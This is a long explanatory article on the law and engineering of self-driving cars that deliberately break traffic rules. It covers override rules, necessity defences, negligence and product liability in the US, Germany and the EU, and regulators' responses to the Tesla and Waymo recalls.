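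California went further in its 2018 deployment regulations, which required manufacturers to certify that their cars were designed to comply with the state's Vehicle Code and local rules, except when necessary to enhance the safety of the cars' occupants or other road users. This exception is an override rule written into the regulations, and it is broader than the one D'Amato and colleagues propose because it doesn't require an imminent collision. It might cover moving a metre over the line beside a crowded pavement, for example. The word "necessary" still limits the exception, since a manufacturer would have trouble showing that a car needed to cross the line if it could have slowed down instead.

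The exception protects occupants and other road users without ranking them, and it has no separate condition protecting third parties. A planner that moved a danger from a pedestrian to a cyclist could arguably qualify because it enhanced the pedestrian's safety, although the regulation presumably wasn't meant to allow this.

The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force by May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. In January, NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, asked for comments on the UN template in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), but the notice imposed no duties on manufacturers. Sidley considered it almost certain that the United States would not copy the UN text into its regulations. Sidley also noted that the text is less prescriptive than typical US vehicle standards, which federal law requires to be specific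 and objective. In February, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill to clarify NHTSA's authority and replace the patchwork of state rules with a clearer federal framework.

China has told the UN forum that automated cars should follow the same traffic rules as human drivers in the country where they operate. Its submission, *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (GlobalAutoRegs), describes a test with 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria, which testers apply in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads. The submission proposes a test method, not a statute, and clearly addresses only compliance. Testers could identify rule-breaking more consistently with 398 criteria than with a phrase like "careful and competent", but they would still need to know how to score a car that broke one criterion to meet another.

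### From section 1e to a planner constraint

The German procedure for a blocked lane is the most detailed of these provisions, so an engineer might expect to encode it easily. Let V(x) be the violation score of trajectory x for all traffic rules, and let r(x) be the risk that x creates for the person it endangers most. The planner may then drive x only if:

V(x) = 0, or (no lawful way to continue ∧ the supervisor has released x ∧ r(x) ≤ ε)

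The first part is a hard constraint, and the part in brackets is the override rule. If V(x) is above zero and any condition in the brackets fails, the planner discards x. If no acceptable trajectory continues the trip, the car stays in a minimal risk condition.

Section 1e doesn't specify how long a car must be blocked before it has "no lawful way to continue", so engineers have to set a time limit. A planner that looks ten seconds ahead finds no lawful way past a truck, but it also finds none past a long red light. The software has to recognise that the light will change and estimate whether the truck will leave. If the limit is 20 seconds, supervisors will receive many requests about trucks that were about to move, but if it is ten minutes, the car will hold up the street.

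The condition also depends on whether crossing the line is unlawful. One German court rule that Zin and colleagues collected allows crossing "only in exceptional cases". If the truck is such a case, V(x) is zero and the car may pass without a supervisor.

The limit ε stands for the requirement that the manoeuvre must not endanger anyone. No manoeuvre has zero risk, so somebody has to choose a value or a substitute that the car can measure, such as a clear view of the road. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car needs to travel 30 metres in the oncoming lane at 5 m/s, which takes 6 seconds, and that it can see 120 metres ahead. An unseen vehicle could be just beyond that distance. The car therefore needs to see its own 30 metres plus the distance the other vehicle covers before the car is back in its lane:

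| Assumed speed of oncoming vehicle | Extra time margin | View needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | None | 113 m | Pass |
| 50 km/h | 1 second | 127 m | Refuse |
| 60 km/h | None | 130 m | Refuse |

The same car, on the same road and with the same permission from the supervisor, passes or refuses depending on a one-second margin and on whether the engineer assumes that other drivers keep to a 50 km/h limit. The statute supports all three rows about equally well.

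A release must also remain valid when the car replans. A planner that works ten times a second will replace the trajectory the supervisor approved many times before the car is past the truck. An engineer could define the release as a corridor and a time window, and let the planner change the path within them. The formula should also specify which rule the supervisor has waived. As written, it would let the car exceed the speed limit while crossing the line, because V(x) combines all the traffic rules. A safer version would replace V(x) with one score per rule and relax only the score for the line.

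## Who is liable when a car breaks a rule on purpose?

Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a two-lane road when a pedestrian steps out 22 metres ahead. With the braking and steering figures used earlier, the taxi needs 25 metres to stop but only about 18 metres to swerve clear. If it brakes in its lane, it hits the pedestrian at about 7 m/s. It can miss the pedestrian by crossing the double yellow line, but it might then hit a cyclist coming round the bend ahead.

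The manufacturer could be sued whether the car breaks the rule or obeys it. An injured cyclist can argue that the car broke the law because its maker designed it to. An injured pedestrian can argue that the car obeyed a rule when breaking it would have prevented the injury. In California, breaking the law raises a presumption of negligence, but obeying it does not prove the absence of negligence, according to case law cited in *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se*, an instruction for civil juries from the Judicial Council of California. A 1959 California case cited by D'Amato and colleagues requires drivers to swerve as well as brake to avoid a collision if that would be reasonable.

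Few American statutes settle how these arguments apply to software. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a comparative study, finds that state laws differ and leave gaps, and that federal guidance is not legally binding. Courts therefore decide claims case by case, using general tort law (the law of civil wrongs) and contract law.

### The necessity defence

A defendant who pleads necessity admits breaking the law but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. Florida sets out the defence in a standard instruction for criminal juries, which appears in the Florida Supreme Court's *In re: Standard Jury Instructions in Criminal Cases* (2014). It has six elements, and a planner's log could supply evidence on each:

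| Element | The centre-line swerve | Useful record |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant reasonably believed there was an emergency and did not intentionally cause it | A pedestrian is in the lane | Detection confidence and approach speed |
| The emergency threatened significant harm to the defendant or someone else | The car would hit the pedestrian at about 7 m/s | Predicted impact speed |
| The harm was real, imminent and impending | The pedestrian is about one second away | Predicted time to collision |
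| The defendant had no other reasonable way to avoid it | Braking takes 25 metres | Lawful trajectories the planner rejected |
| The defendant broke the law in order to avoid it | The car crosses only after predicting a collision | The override rule and when it took effect |
| The harm avoided outweighs the harm caused | Clear if the lane was empty, disputed if the car hit a cyclist | The car's view of the oncoming lane |

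The defendant doesn't have to prove all this. Jurors who have a reasonable doubt about whether the defendant acted out of necessity must acquit. However, the instruction is for crimes, such as reckless driving, and Florida treats most traffic violations as non-criminal infractions.

The sixth element is the hardest to meet if the car hits the cyclist. Under the instruction, jurors compare the harm avoided with the harm caused, and the cyclist may be hurt as badly as the pedestrian would have been. But jurors must also use the circumstances at the time to judge whether the violation was necessary, so it matters whether the lane appeared empty and how much of it the sensors could detect.

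### Two cases about human drivers

D'Amato and colleagues cite two court decisions to argue that American law already permits traffic violations in an emergency. Both decisions support this claim less than their best-known passages suggest.

In *People v. Morris* (1987), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of California upheld Ronald Morris's conviction for reckless driving. He had ridden a motorcycle through a red light and past a stop sign, and had used a bicycle lane to overtake traffic. A police officer doing about 70 mph could not keep up. Morris claimed he was hurrying home because his girlfriend appeared to be having a miscarriage. A necessity defense fails if there is a reasonable lawful alternative, and Morris could have telephoned for an ambulance.

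D'Amato and colleagues quote the judge's remark that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". The remark was an aside about drivers taking themselves, or presumably a passenger, to hospital, and it did not help Morris. Braking is a self-driving car's equivalent of the telephone, so a plea of necessity would probably fail if braking alone would have prevented the collision.

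The second decision is the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals' *Leming v. State* (2016), which D'Amato and colleagues call *Leming v. Texas*. Police had stopped James Leming for swerving, and he later pleaded guilty to driving while intoxicated. Only four of the nine judges joined the passage that lets drivers leave their lane to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist. They were interpreting a statute that requires drivers to stay in one lane "as nearly as practical", so the passage isn't about necessity.

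In *State v. Hardin* (2022), a majority of the same court, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, rejected the four judges' reading. A tyre of Hardin's rented truck had crossed a lane marking for a few seconds with no other vehicles nearby. The court held that leaving a lane breaks this statute only if the driver does it unsafely. According to Abbott's *Straightening out the FTMSL statute* (2024), an article for Texas prosecutors, eight of the state's regional appeal courts had required proof of danger before that ruling and five had not. A developer encoding the statute before November 2022 would have needed different versions for different parts of the state.

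*Hardin* supports the argument that a car may briefly leave its lane when nobody is near. But both cases involved lines between lanes going in the same direction. Other Texas provisions govern driving on the left of the road, so neither decision settles whether the taxi may cross the double yellow line.

### Whose belief counts?

Florida's jury instruction requires that the defendant "actually believed" the danger was real, but a planner has only a probability that there is a pedestrian. Florida's traffic statute treats the driving system as the car's operator for assessing compliance with traffic law, but this doesn't make the software a person prosecutors can charge. They would have to charge the company or someone who works for it, and no one at the company saw the pedestrian.

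The company could argue that its engineers believed in advance that crossing an empty lane is necessary when the sensors clearly detect a person and no lawful trajectory avoids a collision. The software then checks whether those conditions are met. A prosecutor could reply that an engineer at a desk two years earlier was not in an emergency. Under the jury instruction, threats of future harm do not count, and jurors are to consider the defendant's circumstances at the time of the offence.

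The company has the better argument on timing, because an override rule has no effect until a collision is imminent. Similarly, a nurse who follows an emergency procedure is responding to a present threat, even though the hospital wrote the procedure in advance. The requirement of an actual belief is harder to meet, because the company is charged over one event, while the belief attributed to it would be a general one about a type of scene.

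The requirement also separates necessity from minimising expected harm. In the earlier example of a pedestrian who might not be there, swerving had the lower expected harm even with only a 0.10 chance that the pedestrian was real. But someone who thinks the road is probably empty does not "actually" believe that a person is in danger. The defence fits much better at a probability of 0.95, even if the pedestrian turns out to be a shadow, because Florida allows for a mistake if the danger looked so real that a cautious and prudent person would have thought breaking the law was the only way to avoid it.

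### If the car caused the danger

Suppose the speed limit on the taxi's road is 65 km/h. At that speed, the taxi could have stopped in about 20 metres, so the pedestrian was in danger only because the taxi was speeding. A court may then reject a plea of necessity, even if swerving was the better choice.

Florida's wording is more lenient. It excludes only emergencies the defendant *intentionally* caused, and a company whose car drives 7 km/h too fast does not intend to endanger anyone. Civil law is stricter. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 420. Negligence per se* (2025) excuses a violation in an emergency only if the defendant's own misconduct did not cause the emergency. The injured person could still sue over the speeding even if a jury excused the swerve.

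The seconds before the pedestrian appeared may therefore matter more than the swerve. A log that starts when the override rule takes effect would leave out the evidence of whether the car was approaching too fast.

### When a violation counts as negligence

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a court treats breaking a safety law as negligence. The *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American law, also requires that the law be meant to prevent the type of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. Laws against crossing a centre line exist largely to prevent head-on crashes, so the cyclist meets both conditions. A passenger who hits their head on the window during the swerve would have a weaker case, because those laws aren't meant to prevent that kind of accident.

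The *Restatement* excuses a violation in five situations:

- The person is a child or has a physical disability or incapacity that makes the violation reasonable.
- The person takes reasonable care in trying to obey.
- The person neither knows nor should know the facts that make the law apply.
- The law's requirements are presented to the public in a confusing way.
- Obeying would involve a greater risk of physical harm than disobeying.

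Some of these excuses could cover errors. If snow hid the line, for instance, the company could argue that the car had no way to detect it. The company would need the last excuse to defend a deliberate swerve. An older version of the *Restatement*, which California's instruction quotes, has a separate excuse for emergencies, and its example is a driver who swerves into the left lane to avoid a child.

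The excuse that obeying the rule would have been more dangerous is close to a comparison of expected harm. It doesn't require an imminent collision or a belief that the danger is certain. If there was a 0.10 chance that the pedestrian was real, the company could therefore rely on the lower expected harm of swerving in a civil case, even though the same swerve would probably fail the criminal test of necessity. The burden of proof is also different. In California the company has to prove the excuse, so it loses if its records are missing or unclear.

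The California Court of Appeal's decision in *Casey v. Russell* (1982) shows how strictly courts can treat these excuses. Two cars had collided on a bend on a narrow mountain road. One was in the middle of the road to avoid potholes and soft sand. Neither driver had sounded the horn, which the law required drivers to do on a blind bend if the road was too narrow for two cars to pass. The jury found neither driver liable, but the court ordered a new trial because the instructions might have let jurors excuse drivers simply for behaving like ordinary prudent people. To be excused, a driver needs special circumstances that prevented or justified disobeying the particular law, and it isn't enough that "nobody does it."

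This reasoning undermines the argument that a self-driving car may roll through stop signs or cross solid lines because local drivers do. It may also give developers a reason to prefer a hard constraint with a narrow override rule over a small weighted penalty, which lets the car cross the line to save time. California excuses a person of ordinary prudence "who desired to comply with the law", and the hard constraint fits that description much better than the penalty does.

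*Casey* also limits the "imminent peril" doctrine, which makes allowances for a person who chooses badly when forced to act quickly. Jurors should generally not hear about the doctrine if the defendant's own negligence created the peril, or if only one course of action was open. A manufacturer has little claim to such allowances, since its engineers had months to compare the options and its planner can compare thousands of trajectories in a tenth of a second.

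### The priority order as evidence

The victim can also claim that the car itself was defective. According to Wittenberg, in a post for a University of Illinois law journal, a victim claiming strict product liability must show that the product was defective when it left the manufacturer, that the defect made it unreasonably dangerous, and that the defect caused the injury. The victim doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

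To decide whether a product's design is defective, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For most products, experts have to argue about a part that nobody built, but for a car controlled by a rulebook, the alternative may be the same software with two rules in a different order. An injured pedestrian's expert could rerun the recorded scene with the collision rule ranked above the centre-line rule and show the car passing safely.

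One replay doesn't show that the alternative is better overall. The manufacturer can run thousands of other scenes to show whom the new priority order would injure. A pedestrian suing a company whose cars stay in lane would want the jury to see a result like the earlier one for 1,000 uncertain detections, in which swerving caused less harm overall. A company whose car had swerved into a cyclist would want the jury to see it too. The cyclist's lawyer could answer with a third design, in which the car slows before the bend and needs neither option.

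In a lawsuit, a company can use its written priority order to show that it thought about emergencies, consulted lawyers and limited its override to cases where the car detected a clear lane. The plaintiff can use the same document to show that the company knew the harm its design would cause. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto, partly because of evidence that Ford knew of cheap ways to protect the fuel tank and did not use them. Jurors might react similarly to a list that ranked arriving on time above keeping clear of cyclists.

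Weights can look even worse, because a lawyer can use them to calculate trade-offs, such as how much clearance the planner would give up to drive faster. A company that put following distance in its lowest tier, as the W-SQP research planner did, would have trouble explaining that choice after a rear-end crash.

A defendant who has to prove an excuse needs records, because an unexplained swerve across a double yellow line would leave the presumption of negligence in place. Companies might think it safer to write nothing down, or to use a neural planner with no explicit ranking, but either choice could make an excuse harder to prove. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review, notes that requiring black boxes can help determine liability. A legal duty to keep logs would also prevent careful companies from being disadvantaged by recording more than their competitors.

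### The "computer driver" proposal

Some researchers think product liability is the wrong tool for everyday crashes. In *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, Koopman (2023) outlines an alternative he developed with the law professor William Widen. When software drives negligently, the law would treat it as a "computer driver" and make the manufacturer pay. Product liability would keep its more usual role.

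*Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) describes the computer driver as a legal category that legislatures would have to create. This category would keep the current US division of work, in which the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers. Manufacturers could still argue that the victim was partly at fault, as human drivers can.

*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2023) defines the standard of care as that of an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. Koopman stresses that this means a reasonable driver, not an average one. In the taxi's case, a jury applying this standard would ask whether such a driver would have crossed the line with that view of the bend. It would not need to decide whether the rulebook was defective, and the victim might not need an expert to examine the software.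 The company's priority order would matter less, because the jury would be judging how the car drove.

A good overall safety record would not settle who is liable either. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine self-driving cars that cut pedestrian deaths by 90% but cause every remaining death by rolling through a stop sign. They doubt the public would accept this. Under ordinary negligence law, a human driver couldn't excuse such a death by pointing to years of careful driving.

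Cars that share control with a person need further rules. Widen and Koopman, in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, distinguish testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional driving, and specify who is mainly responsible in each mode and during transitions. Under their proposal, for a short period after the car asks a person to take over, the law could not find that person partly at fault. If the software swerved the car into the oncoming lane and then handed over control, the manufacturer could not blame the person for failing to steer back at once.

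One objection is that victims should not have to prove negligence. Wittenberg considers strict product liability the most efficient way to allocate the cost of crashes. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* goes further and calls for a new legal regime, because driver negligence will become a minor cause of accidents as automated vehicles replace conventional ones. It compares the change to workers' compensation, which pays injured employees without proof of fault.

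Under a no-fault scheme, the pedestrian and the cyclist could both recover compensation, whether or not the car broke a rule. The manufacturer would then have a financial reason to choose the policy with the lowest total payments. That policy would only roughly minimise expected harm, because compensation for lost earnings is higher for people with higher incomes. A negligence standard gives the manufacturer more reason to make the car drive like a careful human.

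Others want to limit what manufacturers pay. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* cites a proposal to cap manufacturers' liability if they take reasonable steps to control risk. It also warns that requirements manufacturers find too threatening could keep automated vehicles off the market. According to the same review, Koopman blames manufacturers' lobbying for much of the current patchwork of state laws.

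The standard is also open to dispute. A reasonable human might freeze or brake when a pedestrian steps out, so a jury might excuse a car that did the same, even if its software had time to find a safe way round. Different juries could reach opposite verdicts on identical swerves by identical cars, which would leave engineers unsure what to program.

### Criminal responsibility

Civil claims decide who pays, while a criminal charge requires a defendant who can be blamed. When a person is at the wheel, prosecutors usually focus on that person. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

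If the driver's seat is empty, prosecutors can't charge the person sitting in it. To convict an engineer of causing a death, they would generally have to prove a serious personal failure, such as approving an override rule despite tests showing that it ignored cyclists. Many people write, train and approve a planner, so possibly no single person made the decisive choice. A regulator may still be able to penalise the company.

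*Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (Giannini and Kwik, 2023) compares the models that Singapore, France and the UK have pioneered for this problem. French law can hold the manufacturer criminally responsible for death or injury caused by negligence while the driving system is in control. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the person in the driving seat immunity from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and makes it a crime for the company to give false safety information. If a British car swerved across the line and killed the cyclist, prosecutors could charge the company if it had given the authorities false safety information about its override rule, but they could not charge the person in the seat over the swerve.

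### Germany

Germany separates compensation from blame more clearly than American states do. Under section 7 of its Road Traffic Act, a vehicle's keeper must compensate anyone injured by its operation, even if nobody was at fault. The only general exception is force majeure, which does not include a pedestrian stepping into the road. For a driverless taxi, the keeper is normally the company that runs it.

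The keeper's insurer therefore pays if the taxi crosses the line and hits the cyclist, whether or not the swerve was justified. It also pays if the taxi stays in its lane and hits the pedestrian, although the pedestrian's own carelessness may reduce the amount. If an automated driving function caused the harm, the Act limits payments for deaths and injuries in one accident to €10 million, double the usual limit. The insurer can then try to recover its money from the manufacturer, and the two companies would argue over the override rule.

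*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* reports that the law firm Dentons considers Germany's division of liability between manufacturer, owner and driver a balanced model for other countries. A driverless car has a technical supervisor instead of a driver. The supervisor is liable only for their own fault, and the keeper's insurance must cover that liability.

Necessity can be a defence against punishment. Section 16 of Germany's Act on Regulatory Offences justifies breaking a rule to avert a present danger if there is no other way to avert it. The protected interest must substantially outweigh the one harmed, and the act must be an appropriate means. Section 34 of the Criminal Code applies the same test to crimes. Swerving into a visibly empty lane to save a life easily passes, because the life outweighs the interest in obeying a road marking. German lawyers generally hold that one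 life can't outweigh another, so the defence would not justify deliberately steering into the cyclist to save the pedestrian.

The German test doesn't mention the defendant's reasonable belief, but courts usually require that the defendant knew of the danger and acted to avert it. That raises the same difficulty as in Florida, because the engineer never saw this pedestrian. German criminal law applies only to human beings, although authorities can fine companies.

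The defence of necessity is much less help to a supervisor who lets a car pass a double-parked truck, because the car is in no danger. The supervisor's best argument is that section 1e would make little sense if every manoeuvre it allowed a supervisor to approve were still an offence.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Cars sold earlier remain under the old rules, but a later software update could bring an older car under the new directive if it changes the car substantially. A new override rule might count as a substantial change.

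The directive expressly counts software as a product. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer that controls its software after the sale, for example through updates, remains liable for defects that arise later. It therefore couldn't escape liability for a bad override rule by showing that the car had left the factory without that rule.

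Victims will find it easier to obtain evidence, because anyone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose what is relevant. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets are protected. The injured cyclist could request the log of the swerve and the priority order behind it. The court may require the company to present both in an understandable form, which matters when the log consists of slack variables. If the company doesn't comply with a disclosure order, the court presumes that the car was defective.

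The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. EU approval rules require a driverless car to obey traffic rules and to avoid foreseeable collisions. The cyclist could argue that the car broke the first requirement by crossing the line, and a pedestrian hit by a car that stayed in lane could argue that the car broke the second. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption, but under a strict reading of the approval rules it risks liability in both cases, as in California.

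The directive gives the manufacturer a defence if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements. A company whose car stayed behind the line might raise this defence against the pedestrian's claim. The defence looks doubtful because the duty to avoid collisions is also a legal requirement, and national law may excuse the swerve.

### Recent verdicts

No court ruling, verdict or settlement reported in 2025 or 2026 appears to decide whether a manufacturer is liable when its software deliberately breaks a traffic rule to avoid a collision. The closest large verdict concerns a violation that nobody committed to avoid harm. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a junction while its driver reached for a dropped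 phone. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

The jury awarded about $243 million against Tesla, including $200 million in punitive damages. It found the car's design defective and Tesla's warnings inadequate, and it assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver. A driverless taxi has no driver to share the blame, so more of it could fall on the manufacturer. But the jury did not have to decide whether breaking the rule was the safer choice, which would be the main issue in a case about a car that swerved across the centre line. Settlements are unlikely to answer that question, because they set no precedent and companies often keep the terms confidential.

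## How have regulators responded when driverless cars broke traffic rules?

In the United States, police deal with traffic violations one at a time, while NHTSA deals with defects that affect a whole fleet. If software keeps breaking a traffic rule in a way that endangers people, NHTSA can treat that as a safety defect, and the manufacturer then has to recall the cars, usually by updating their software. The manufacturer must also file a report on the problem, and these reports are often the best public evidence of why a car broke a rule.

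### Tesla's rolling stops

From October 2020, Tesla deliberately allowed the test version of its "Full Self-Driving" system, which a human driver has to supervise, to break traffic law by rolling through some stop signs. According to Tesla's 2022 recall report, the car could do this only when approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph, with a speed limit of 30 mph or lower on every road into the intersection. Visibility also had to be good, with no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

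This feature was an override rule with carefully written conditions, but it saved time rather than preventing a crash, and traffic law has no exception for saving time. The software worked as Tesla intended, but NHTSA objected to the rule itself. After two meetings with the agency, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and removed the feature, though it knew of no crashes or injuries the feature had caused.

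A broader recall in February 2023 covered 362,758 Teslas. NHTSA had found that the system could enter an intersection without a complete stop, drive straight from a turn-only lane, or respond too slowly to a change in the speed limit. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but updated the software.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas with the system. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars had run red lights, and others had entered oncoming lanes. By early December the agency had identified at least 80 violations and had sent Tesla detailed questions. The opening notice did not establish whether the software misread the signals and lane markings or recognised them and gave priority to something else. It also did not find the system defective, because a preliminary evaluation is only the first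 formal stage of an investigation.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. Georgia has a similar law. A video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025. It thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

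Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted in December. Its software is designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A version released on 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

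Waymo has not published the rules themselves, but the notation used earlier for ranked traffic rules, with [O] for an obligation, can represent the fault:

- r1: school bus with active signals ⇒ [O] stay stopped
- r2: blocking a priority vehicle ⇒ [O] move
- r2 > r1

The new predictions made r2 apply when it should not have, and the ranking then let r2 override r1. Both the predictions and the ranking were at fault, because the same wrong prediction would not have moved the car if r1 had ranked higher. The feature for priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour under the earlier software, so engineers could have tested it thoroughly then and found nothing wrong. An override rule therefore needs retesting whenever the software that supplies its inputs changes.

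Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. The new software no longer prioritizes moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. Its Safety Board decided on the recall on 2 December, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

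By then the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. The trade publication School Bus Fleet reported that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote to reassure the district on 5 November. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the update, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November.

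### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo passed another school bus in Austin, this time after a remote assistant answered its question incorrectly. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, published a preliminary account in March. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

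According to the NTSB, the car first applied the correct rule, and then a human assistant gave it false information. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause and did not explain why the assistant answered "No". Waiting unnecessarily behind a bus would delay the car by perhaps a minute, but passing it wrongly could kill a child. Engineers could reduce that risk by requiring answers from more than one person before the car moves, at least when its cameras still indicate that the signals are active.

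The Waymo was one of six vehicles that passed the bus during that stop. The other five were ordinary passenger vehicles, which shows that human drivers also pass illegally, though this does not excuse the Waymo.

### Did the school-bus update work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

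The fact that most of the incidents followed the update is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the update lasted almost a year. In a hypothetical case with 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the next eight months of school, 60% of the incidents would have followed the update, even though the monthly rate had fallen from 5 to about 1.9. To tell whether the update had helped, NHTSA would need to know how many school buses the cars met in each period.

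Waymo's reply is also inconclusive, because a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation, and many schools close for the summer. The later incidents may have several causes. The one on 12 January involved a remote assistant's mistake, which a new priority order could not have prevented. NHTSA will examine what caused the others as part of its query.

A separate investigation concerns a Waymo that struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is examining whether the car used appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time and obeyed posted speed limits. Waymo described the reduction in impact speed as evidence of its software's safety benefit, in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026). A car could brake well once a child appears and still fail in its separate duty to approach a school slowly.

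### Construction zones

In spring 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed parts of freeways on at least three days. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, and more incidents followed in the autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | What happened | Waymo's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | The car did not recognise them |
| 19 April | 5 | The same | The same |
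| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area | Wrong priority, failure to recognise the zone, or both |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Closed freeway lanes | "Unusual circumstances" |
| 9 November | 3 | Closed freeway lanes | The same |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo amended on 2 July, explains the first 13 incidents. It attributes those in Phoenix to failures of perception or interpretation. For the Bay Area, Waymo wrote that the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone. That wording leaves open whether the priority order failed in all, some or none of the seven Bay Area incidents.

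If the order did fail, this case comes closest to an override for safety. The car would have crossed a lane closure to avoid another danger and ended up somewhere worse. Waymo did not identify the other hazards in its report, so outsiders can't judge how serious they were or whether slowing down would have been enough. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, said it accelerated to about 70 mph in the construction lane and that nobody answered his calls for help, according to The Washington Times (2026).

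Waymo restricted freeway driving while it prepared a remedy. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them more appropriately against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Slowing down is useful even if the other two changes fail, because the car can do it without being certain that it is in a construction zone. Waymo also made its remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered a construction zone. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

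### California's freeway order

The update did not keep every car out of closed lanes. In mid-November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (FOX 11 Los Angeles, 2026) reported that Waymo linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. According to the DMV, three Waymo cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame, and a fourth had tried to pass a highway patrol car that was deliberately slowing traffic. The fourth car briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

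The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were present in the zones. Its order did not stop the company from operating on other roads. Waymo then suspended freeway driving across the country and, on 19 November, filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles over closed lanes while it was still working on a software remedy. Until the remedy is ready, keeping the cars off freeways prevents the problem, whether or not anyone knows its cause.

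Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The public accounts don't establish whether the cars failed to detect the closures or detected them and entered anyway. The reason for the attempt to pass the patrol car is also unclear. The software might have treated it as a slow vehicle, or recognised a police operation and still prioritised making progress. Engineers would have to fix perception if the software missed the closures or the police operation, and the priority order if it recognised them and proceeded anyway.

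### A police officer's hand signals

The other recall of 19 November concerned a fault that could make a car that had stopped for an officer's hand signal move again without permission. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions but was in a collision after something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating its fleet on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

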